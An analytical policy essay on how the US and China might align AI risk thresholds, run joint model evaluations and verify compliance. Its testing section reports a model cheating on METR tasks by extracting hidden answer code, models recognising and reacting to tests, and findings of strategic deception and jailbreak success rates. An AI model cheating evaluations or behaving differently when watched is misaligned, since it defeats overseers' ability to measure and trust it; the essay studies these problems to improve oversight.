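Anthropic's new policy gives unofficial channels another use. The company promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research can contain the risks, it will match their protections and delay its own models until it has done so. Those competitors could include Chinese companies, and Anthropic would currently struggle to get such evidence about them. A shared way of describing safeguards would be a first step toward getting it.

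### Different dangers, different priorities

AI developers' frameworks do not divide neatly by country, which weakens another objection to common thresholds, that they would cover the wrong risks for either China or the United States because the two countries worry about different things. The objection is partly right, since people in private talks have argued over what "AI safety" means. But Shanghai AI Lab tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, all of which are familiar to American developers. It also tests for persuasion and manipulation. Google DeepMind is closer to Shanghai AI Lab than to OpenAI on this subject, because it has a capability level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

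A laboratory's framework isn't government policy, though, and Chinese regulators may care more about content than about pathogens. But the two governments don't need to rank the dangers in the same order. They could agree on thresholds for one or two dangers and leave the rest to national rules. Known biological and chemical weapons are a good candidate because all four frameworks cover them. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to talks between private experts because nobody can study the subject fully without classified information, which is partly why OpenAI moved them out of its main categories.

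Security will be harder to agree on. For its most advanced thresholds, Anthropic recommends protection strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, from stealing a model. In practice those states include China, which is unlikely to endorse a standard that treats it as an attacker. Anthropic's text could offer a way around this, because countries inside a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats, but an American company seems unlikely to relax its security on those grounds soon.

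### What an unofficial group could draft

The least ambitious product is a bilingual glossary. It would be useful even in English, because Google's "critical" capability level for weapons is closer to OpenAI's "High" level than to its "Critical" level. If a translator used the same Chinese word for both companies' "critical", a reader in Beijing would think Google was describing a much more dangerous model. The glossary should also define "red line", which means a prohibition for IDAIS but a threshold at which a developer suspends work in the Shanghai framework. It should distinguish a model from the system around it, because whether Astra crosses the IDAIS red line on cyberattacks depends on that distinction.

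A table of equivalences would take more work than the table above, which shows only how the wording of the definitions differs. A better method would be to describe about ten imaginary models in detail, like the one that makes a virus with robots, and ask people from each company to classify them independently. The group could then find out whether each disagreement came from the definition or from how someone read it. Nobody would need to reveal anything about a real model, so lawyers on both sides might allow it.

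The group could also write a common template with the seven parts of a threshold, for each developer to complete in its own way. OpenAI might enter 36.4% as an indicator, while a Chinese developer might use a different test. Competitors could see from the blank entries if a company had no safety margin, or nobody outside its management who could overrule a decision to release.

The template would not make the thresholds equal, and a developer could fill it in carelessly. But with ten hypothetical models and four sets of answers to compare, officials could argue about a particular case, which is easier than arguing about what "dangerous" means.

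## Agreeing on how to test a model

Two laboratories can adopt the same threshold, choose the same test score as its indicator, and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. A score depends on many choices that the definition of a threshold usually leaves out, and in June METR (2026) showed how much one of these choices can change the score.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such attempts.

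| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

All three treatments are defensible. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes seems wrong for a test of programming, but it might be right for a test of hacking, where people worry about a model's ability to find holes in a system. If an agreement set a threshold at 50 hours, Sol would be below it if cheating counted as failure and above it under the other two treatments.

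METR, the outside evaluator, did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but it had to rely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Harness, attempts and models that recognise a test

The test harness can matter more than the treatment of cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, well above its best score with the first.

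OpenAI had already looked into a similar gap. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two employees, explains that the standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra.

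ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models fairly and now publishes both scores. For a threshold on dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker would use whatever works best. OpenAI investigated its puzzle score because it looked too low, but a company whose model scores low on a weapons test has much less incentive to look for a fault in the harness.

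Readers can easily miss the difference between harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

The number of attempts can change a score just as much. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 30% of its attempts. Its score will be 30% if testers report the average, but about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if they allow ten attempts and require only one success. The 97% figure is a better guide to the danger if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% figure is better if one failure would alert the defenders.

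Bengio and colleagues warned that models can recognise when they are being tested, which is another source of disagreement. If one laboratory's prompts look like an exam and another's look like office work, the same model may give them different results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the international network of state AI institutes, tells testers to report any sign that a model has recognised the test, but warns that a model may recognise it without writing that it has.

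Testers can run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If the scores differ, the model is probably reacting to the signs. If the scores match, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

### What ten runs can show

Some differences between scores are due to luck. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a "range", a simulated computer network that models try to attack from start to finish. One checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, that gap could be luck, even though it looks as if the model's ability doubled.

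An exact 95% interval gives the success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the upper end is the rate *p* at which a model would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ + 120p³(1 − p)⁷ = 0.025

The upper end of the range is about 65%. The lower end is about 7%, the success rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for six successes gives a range of 26% to 88%.

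These two intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, so it is better to compare the checkpoints directly. If the nine successes in the 20 runs were divided at random between two groups of ten, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well have been better, but these runs alone do not show it.

Now suppose an agreement says that safeguards begin when a model can finish the range at least half the time.

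| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Position relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Unclear |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Unclear |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | Below |
| 60 of 100 | 49.7% to 69.7% | Just unclear |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | Above |

With ten runs, the answer depends on the burden of proof. Neither checkpoint has crossed the threshold if testers must show that a model's success rate is above 50%, but both need safeguards if testers must show that it is below 50%. Ten runs settle the question only when a model succeeds at most once or at least nine times. Five runs can never settle it, because even five successes give an interval that starts at 48%.

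Under the first rule, a company could avoid safeguards by running very few tests, whereas under the second it would have to run more tests to show that its model was safe. The second rule therefore gives companies a better incentive, although it would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model.

The number of runs needed depends on how far the model's true success rate is from the threshold. If the true rate is 30%, about 50 runs give testers a four in five chance of showing that it is below 50%. If it is 60%, they need about 200 runs for the same chance of showing that it is above 50%, and if it is 55%, they need about 800. To show that two checkpoints with true rates of 30% and 60% differ, testers need between 40 and 50 runs of each.

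More runs on the same range would not show whether the range resembles the networks attackers care about. Testers with a limited budget may learn more by adding different tasks than by repeating a single task hundreds of times.

### What the state institutes learned by testing together

State AI institutes have already tried to run tests together. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not among the ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

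*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The third and most recent, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The US did not take part in it.

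*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the first of the exercise's two parts, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, and Singapore ran them on two models. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people then checked the judgements.

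UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested conversations. The models and topics also changed between the exercises, so the drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that agents are less safe than chatbots. The scoring rules also lowered the results, because an agent failed any harmless task it refused.

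The findings about the judge models are more useful to somebody writing a standard. The two models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. If people would pass 40% of an agent's answers, a judge that wrongly passes 30% of the bad answers and wrongly fails 12.5% of the good ones will disagree with people 23% of the time and pass 53% of the answers. A laboratory that relied on this judge would report a score 13 points higher than one that used human graders.

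Adan and colleagues note that judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A shared American and Chinese test would probably use English and Mandarin, for which models have much more training data, but people would still need to check the judges in both languages.

The second part, on hacking, was closer to an experiment on test methods. The UK, the EU and Australia gave two openly available models 40 tasks from one benchmark and 79 from another. They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each task and the same tools, then changed one setting at a time. Neither changing the instructions nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process produced almost no extra successes.

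These results seem to contradict what happened with Astra, possibly because the models were weak. One solved only about 8% of the harder set in the baseline. If a model can't solve a task at all, a better harness may not help. UK AISI itself warns that stronger models could respond differently. Testers who want to know how sensitive a score is should probably choose a strong model and tasks it solves about half the time.

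One setting that did matter was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Seah and colleagues found that at higher temperatures Model E did worse while Model F hardly changed. The summary on UK AISI's website reverses the two models, apparently because somebody swapped the labels. Readers can notice this only because the full results are also public. The institutes also found that the models had run into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

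Adan and colleagues raise the separate problem of who ran the tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada translated and analysed results, but there is no record of either country running a model. Both countries may have chosen these roles, and the records may be incomplete. The United States and China could not divide the work this way, because neither would trust a score that only the other had produced.

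### Separate tests in the United States and China

So far the two countries have mostly tested models separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's R1-0528, from 2025, with leading American models. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, the center found that the Chinese model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often, and that standard tricks for getting around its safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for the American models.

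The first figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because "12 times more often" could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 96% instead of 8%. The second is clearer, but it measures safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model can train its refusals away, so the difference between 94% and 8% might not matter much to a determined attacker, though it should matter a lot to an ordinary business whose AI agent reads emails from strangers.

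Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 2025 across seven areas of risk. The tests raised concerns about biological and chemical risks in most leading models and found warning signs that several models would deceive people strategically. These results mainly concern what models can or tend to do, so they neither confirm nor contradict the American results on safeguards.

The American test would be fairly easy to check because R1-0528 is open. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the test if it had the prompts, settings and scoring rules. The two sides would do better still to agree on these before either had a result to defend.

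### A joint test of an open model

An open model is the obvious choice for a joint test. It need not be weak, since Casper and Mindermann estimate that the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Shanghai AI Lab and an American non-profit evaluator, for example, could carry one out in five steps.

1. The laboratories agree on the tasks. They could write 500 new ones on harmless subjects, such as repairing faulty software, in both English and Mandarin. New tasks are better than public ones because the model may have seen the public ones in training. The laboratories also write down in advance how they will count cheating, refusals and broken tasks, and how large a gap between their scores would need explaining.
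2. They freeze the model and the harness. Each downloads the same files and compares a digital fingerprint of them. They fix the instructions, tools, temperature and number of attempts, and record the exact version of the code. NAAIMES warns that a compressed model or a software bug can quietly make a model perform worse, especially when testers host it themselves. The two laboratories might also use different chips, so they should compare answers to a few trial tasks before starting.
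3. They run the test separately, in two rounds. In the first, both use the frozen settings on 400 of the tasks. In the second, each uses those 400 tasks to find its own best way of getting the model to perform, then reports a score on the other 100, which it has not touched. They don't have to reveal their methods in the second round.
4. They exchange the complete logs of the first round, including every prompt, answer, tool call and judgement. Each then scores the other's logs with its own judges.
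5. They explain the discrepancies. If the first-round scores match and the second-round scores do not, the difference probably comes from elicitation. If the first-round scores differ, the exchanged logs can show why.

Suppose the American laboratory reports 42% in the first round and the Chinese laboratory 54%. With 400 tasks each, a gap of 12 points is too large to be due to chance. The Chinese judges then score the American logs and get 51%. So nine of the 12 points come from stricter American judges, and the other three come from the answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The laboratories can read the answers on which their judges disagreed and rewrite the scoring rules.

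The second round would reveal only large differences, because with 100 tasks per laboratory the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points. To measure a gap to within five points, each laboratory might need nearly 800 tasks.

These joint tests do not measure dangerous abilities, so officials should not treat a successful one as proof that the two countries' weapons tests are comparable. Two laboratories might agree closely on software repairs and then disagree about pathogens, where elicitation takes more expertise and neither wants to explain its methods. But faulty hosting, inconsistent judges and small samples can spoil a weapons test as well, and those problems are easier to find on tasks that both sides can discuss openly.

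China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build a "sandbox", a closed environment that a model can't escape. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. If direct contact proved too difficult, a third country could help. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* suggests the UK because of its institute's expertise, and Singapore has led joint tests and hosted Chinese researchers.

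### Tests that are too sensitive to share

Laboratories jointly testing for dangerous abilities would have to withhold some of the material they normally exchange. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that, in a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking test data, along with methods for defeating safeguards. Publishing test questions risks misuse and can also ruin the test, because developers may end up training models on them.

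| Sensitive test | Possible substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about making pathogens or toxins | Two secret sets of questions, written to a shared outline | Whether the questions are equally good |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Harmless experiments that need similar skills | Steps specific to the real weapon |
| Attacks on real software | Practice networks, or flaws that developers have already fixed | The ability to find new flaws |
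| Attempts to defeat safeguards | The number of testers, their hours and their success rate | Whether another team could repeat the result |

Each laboratory writes its own secret set of questions, tests the same five open models, and shares only the scores. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking less than 1% of the time. If the rankings match, both tests probably measure something in common.

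Both secret tests might only be measuring general intelligence, though, since a strong model tends to beat a weak one at almost everything. The laboratories should therefore choose models that are about equally good overall but differ in biology, for instance because one developer removed dangerous material from the training data. If both tests rank that developer's model last, they are probably measuring biological knowledge.

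A trusted host could also keep the questions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks involve analysing images in fields such as genomics, so it isn't a weapons test. But a neutral institute could use the same arrangement to run both countries' questions on an open model and release only the scores. Both governments would have to trust the host, because it would see the questions.

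Keeping questions secret makes it harder to explain a discrepancy. If one laboratory finds that a model can help with a toxin and another finds that it can't, they can't simply exchange logs. They could still compare the number of questions, the experts' qualifications, the scoring rules and the amount of elicitation. This would often reveal a careless mistake, but it probably wouldn't settle a disagreement between two competent teams.

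### From a joint test to a formal standard

A method usually starts as guidance and becomes a standard only after other laboratories have tried it. The state institutes are at the guidance stage. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions. The network then published its first full guidance in July 2026. That guidance builds on NIST's guidance on automated tests, AI 800-2.

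In the July document, the institutes began with the easiest part, which is automated tests of a model's abilities that use existing questions. The document leaves out attempts to defeat safeguards, trials with human novices, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for most problems specific to agents and does not explain how to interpret results. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities depend heavily on the subjects it leaves out. The network plans to work on agents next.

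The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint committee on AI, and both the United States and China belong to it. A country's standards body proposes a project, experts from several countries draft the text, and the national bodies comment and vote. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The process often takes about three years, and developers may release several generations of models in that time.

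A formal standard should probably leave out the test questions and the pass mark. It could specify what testers must record, how many runs they need to support a given claim, how they check automated judges, and how they report cheating. Experts could keep the questions in a separate list and replace any that models have learned or that have become too easy.

Older fields have a way to judge whether a test method is ready. Under ISO 5725, a standard on measurement accuracy, several laboratories test the same material with the same method. They then calculate how much results vary within one laboratory (repeatability) and between laboratories (reproducibility). The first round of the joint test would produce both figures for AI. Two laboratories are too few for a good estimate of reproducibility, so other institutes would need to repeat the test.

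Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects evaluations to be reproducible, so a tested method would be useful there immediately. Standards may also be easier for the United States and China to discuss than binding limits. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said negotiators lacked the necessary data and the two countries saw the risks differently. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

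Standards work is political because companies supply many of the experts on national committees. OpenAI, for example, recommends comparing models with the memory settings it uses in its own products, while ARC Prize wants to keep using the same harness for everyone. A standards committee could require testers to report both scores, as ARC Prize now does, and let governments decide which score a threshold refers to.

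## Verifying that shared standards are kept

Suppose the United States and China agree on a test for whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and on safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold. An American developer then announces that its new model is below the threshold. An official in Beijing can rely on the announcement only if six claims are true:

1. The company ran the agreed test.
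2. It tested the model that customers now use.
3. Its testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability.
4. It reported the results truthfully.
5. It did not train another model in secret.
6. The safeguards it promised are in place.

Officials have to check all six claims, because a cheat will look for the one that is hardest to check. If they have a 95% chance of catching a company that swaps models before a test, but only a 10% chance of catching one that trains a second model in secret, a determined cheat will train the second model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI agreements in general in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by RAND researchers. They think governments could eventually check compliance in six largely separate ways. Three rely on people and could start fairly soon. The other three rely on chips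 or devices attached to them, which a capable cheat could probably still get around.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Cost in secrecy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test reports | Which tests a company says it ran, and the scores | Low, because the company decides what to print | In use |
| Outside evaluators on site | Whether the tests happened as described | High, because evaluators may see unreleased models | In use at a few American companies |
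| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret models, altered results, ignored safeguards | Moderate if reports are narrow and private | Proposed for international use; little new technology needed |
| Signed records of a model's weights | Whether the tested file is the file in use | Very low | Simple version possible now; reliable proof from chips is not |
| Data-centre declarations | Where chips are and what they are running | Moderate to high | Proposed |
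| Chip tracking | Whether chips have gone to undeclared sites | Moderate, but high for military sites | Proposed |
| Checks on or around chips | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Low if the checks work, severe if somebody subverts them | Prototypes |

### The model a company declares

Companies publish long reports on their tests, so outsiders can compare a company's method with the agreed one. But readers cannot tell from these reports whether the company ran a test five times and left out the worst result. Evaluators on site, such as the METR staff inside Anthropic, can read the original logs and question the people who ran the test.

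Evaluators can check a company's test results without rerunning every question. Suppose a company asks its model 1,000 test questions and alters 20 of the recorded answers. An evaluator who reruns 100 questions at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those 20. A model can answer the same question differently each time, though, so one mismatch does not prove fraud. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this randomness.

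It is harder to show that customers are using the model the company tested. The company could start today by publishing a signed and dated hash of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and having the evaluator check that the tested file matches it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

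The chips that serve customers must then confirm that they have loaded the same file. Some chips already have features that could help, such as "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved software. Companies use these features to keep hackers out. In arms control, however, the suspected cheat owns the chip and can take it apart. A Chinese official would also have to trust the American company that designed the chip.

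The hash also has to cover the software around the model, because new tools or a longer memory can raise a score without changing the weights. Companies update their products often, so the agreement would have to state which updates require a new test.

A chip might confirm that it ran a particular program, but neither a chip nor a hash can show that the testers tried hard enough, because a better prompt might have raised the score. The most practical check is probably to give a second team the same model and a fixed budget, and ask it to beat the company's score. If the company reports 30% and the second team reaches 45% in two weeks, the company missed something important. If the second team also gets 30%, the result is less conclusive, because both teams may have missed the same trick.

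This check means giving up a good deal of secrecy, since the second team needs close access to a model that may not be public. The survey by Baker and colleagues does not cover the quality of tests. Even if engineers built everything the survey describes, officials would still have to trust somebody's judgement about elicitation.

### A model that nobody declared

A company could follow every rule for its public model while training a second one elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are difficult to hide. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers have proposed an international limit on AI training.

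Companies would first declare their large data centres and what the chips there are doing. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips available for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. The company declares jobs that account for 840,000 chip-days. The other 60,000 may have been idle time, or the company may have used 2,000 chips for 30 days to train a secret model.

Inspectors could use power meters to tell whether a company's chips are idle, because idle chips use less electricity. They could also use a computer they trust to rerun random parts of the company's declared training and check that the company has not exaggerated how much computing it took. This would show them some of the company's most valuable secrets unless the computer ran the check without showing them the code or data. Baker and colleagues list several parts of this method as unsolved, including how to detect code that a company wrote to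 fool the check.

Small percentage errors also matter more at large sites. If inspectors can account for a site's computing only to within 5%, a company could hide the work of 500 chips at a site with 10,000, or of 50,000 chips at a site with a million, which may be enough to train a frontier model.

The company might instead put the second model in a data centre it has not declared. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so Barnett thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily. Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder, and smuggled chips may have no paperwork. Governments could require the next generation of chips to confirm their location, for example by replying to a trusted server that times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But military data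 centres may also hold many chips, and governments will be reluctant to let a rival track those.

Insiders could reveal a secret project without any of this equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up whistleblower programmes in less than a year, offering asylum and reporting channels that a hostile state cannot easily monitor. International inspectors could also interview staff in neutral places.

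How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 20 people know, or if 200 carefully chosen people each have a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 18%. A Chinese engineer who reported a project to foreigners could be prosecuted under the state secrets law, so the real chance may be even lower.

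Governments can also look for hidden sites with satellites and spies, without asking anyone's permission. But they often can't show other countries the evidence without revealing how they got it, so their accusations may not persuade anyone else.

All of these methods will probably get weaker as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 at the slower rate and about three at the faster rate, for the same training time. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long chip counting will remain useful.

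### Safeguards after release

Anyone can check some safeguards by posing as an ordinary customer and sending the model requests it should refuse. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise the testers from their prompts or internet addresses and give them a safer version of the model. Testers can make themselves harder to recognise by using many ordinary accounts.

Someone posing as a customer cannot learn how a company uses a model internally. An on-site evaluator or a whistleblower may be able to find out. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers are especially useful for security rules that affect people's daily work. If a company promises that nobody can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval, hundreds of employees will know whether that is true.

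A promise to delete a dangerous model is much harder to check. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Companies also make many copies during training. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. These problems are a good reason to check a model's abilities repeatedly during training, before there is a finished model to hide.

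### Britain, Norway and the mock bomb

Nuclear inspectors also have to check claims without exposing secrets. To confirm that a country is dismantling a warhead, they need to know that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but detailed measurements could reveal how the warhead works. In late 2006 the British defence ministry, Norway's radiation protection authority and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, began to look for a solution. VERTIC then served as independent observer while the two countries' laboratories planned trials. The trials were partly official, but they tested an imaginary treaty, so neither government had to commit to anything.

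*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise held in Norway in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that planned to dismantle its last ten bombs of one type. Britain played "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons, whose inspectors watched Torland take apart one of the bombs, a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Reversing their real roles reduced the risk that British experts would reveal real weapons knowledge, and let each team see the other's difficulties.

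The two countries had jointly designed a device called an information barrier, and each built one. A detector measured the gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compared them with those expected from the declared material. The device showed a green light if they matched, or a red light if there was too little of the material or none. It then deleted the measurements.

The inspectors saw only a coloured light, so they needed reasons to trust the device. The engineers built it from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace a part, then take the old one away and examine it.

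Both devices worked in the exercise, but the inspectors depended heavily on their host, Torland. It supplied all the equipment in the secure area, which the inspectors did not authenticate, and its staff took the measurements. The inspectors also spent a long time searching the rooms for hidden radioactive material.

A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Norway inspected a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and described the building ambiguously, so the inspectors misunderstood its purpose and could not work out how someone might smuggle material out. The hosts also refused to explain how they had made the container,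 so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool the detector. The inspectors left without a plan for taking measurements.

The device kept improving, and in 2012 engineers tested it on real plutonium at a nuclear site in Scotland. It checked only whether the ratio of two types of plutonium was above an agreed level, without revealing the ratio. But by 2015 the two countries still had not agreed on how to interpret a result outside the laboratory. Suppose the device wrongly shows red for 5% of genuine items. If Torland honestly presented all ten of its bombs, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one red light. A real treaty would have to specify what happens after a red light.

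### A small trial for AI

An AI trial could start just as modestly, with a harmless open model that everyone treats as secret. An American evaluator and a Chinese laboratory would take turns as host and inspector, with an outside organisation in VERTIC's role. Together they would build a small computer that neither side could tamper with alone. Baker and colleagues call this a "trusted cluster" and list it among the things that still need to be built. The trial would have four steps.

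1. The host registers the hash of its model and the surrounding software, then lets volunteers use the model.
2. The host loads the model into the shared computer, and the inspectors load secret questions on a harmless subject. The computer shows a green light if the model matches the hash and scores below an agreed limit. Otherwise it shows a red light. It then deletes everything else from the test.
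3. The computer replays a random sample of the volunteers' conversations, to check that the same model and filters produced the answers.
4. The host trains a few small models on separate chips and declares the work, while the inspectors read the power meters.

The teams would repeat this 40 times. The host would cheat in 20 of the rounds, chosen by secret draw. It might swap in a weaker model for the test, turn off the volunteers' filters or train an undeclared model.

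| What the trial measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Inspectors catch it in at least 18 of 20 rounds |
| False accusations | Inspectors make at most one in 20 honest rounds |
| Secrecy of the questions | Shown 100 pairs of one real and one fake question, the host's experts pick the real one fewer than 60 times |
| Secrecy of the model | Inspectors who try to guess which of two similar models the host used are right in at most 26 of 40 rounds |
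| Shared understanding | Before the trial, both teams independently write down what a green light proves, and their answers match |

A method that catches 95% of cheating would pass the first test about 92% of the time, compared with about 9% for a method that catches 75%. The pass mark for shared understanding is based on the 2010 exercise, in which the two sides could have found their misunderstanding before anyone entered the building.

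The inspectors must not be able to change the limit and run the test again, because each light gives them a yes-or-no result, and with seven well-chosen limits they could work out the model's score to the nearest percentage point.

A later version could replace the fixed questions with an AI system that examines a secret model and reports only its conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this an "evaluation bot" and estimates that it would take one to four years. The two sides would then have to agree that the bot was trustworthy, which may be no easier than agreeing about the model.

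Passing the trial would not show that the method could stop a government with money and months to prepare. Barnett says chip monitoring has to withstand attacks by such a government. So a second trial should give the host a bigger budget and let it choose its own way to cheat.

### Arms control or confidence-building

How much verification the two countries need depends on the kind of agreement they want. Under a binding limit, each would want strong evidence that the other had not secretly broken it. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes a rival easier to understand, so a government can take part without being sure that the other side is honest.

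In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, former negotiator James Lewis explains why he rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to arms control because both sides came to fear the same thing, and he sees no such shared fear about AI. Governments can restrict missile exports by payload and range, but in his view nobody understands AI well enough to write a lasting limit. Lewis also recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

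His point about lasting limits is strong because companies have often rewritten their own thresholds. His alternative, amending existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention to cover AI, is weaker because that convention has no inspectors, so an AI amendment would also need a way to verify compliance. He also thought China was unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, but the dialogue that began in 2026 is at least some evidence against that.

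Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to such limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the premise, often shared by supporters of limits, that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If it does, a country loses more by keeping a limit that its rival breaks, but it also has more to fear from a race.

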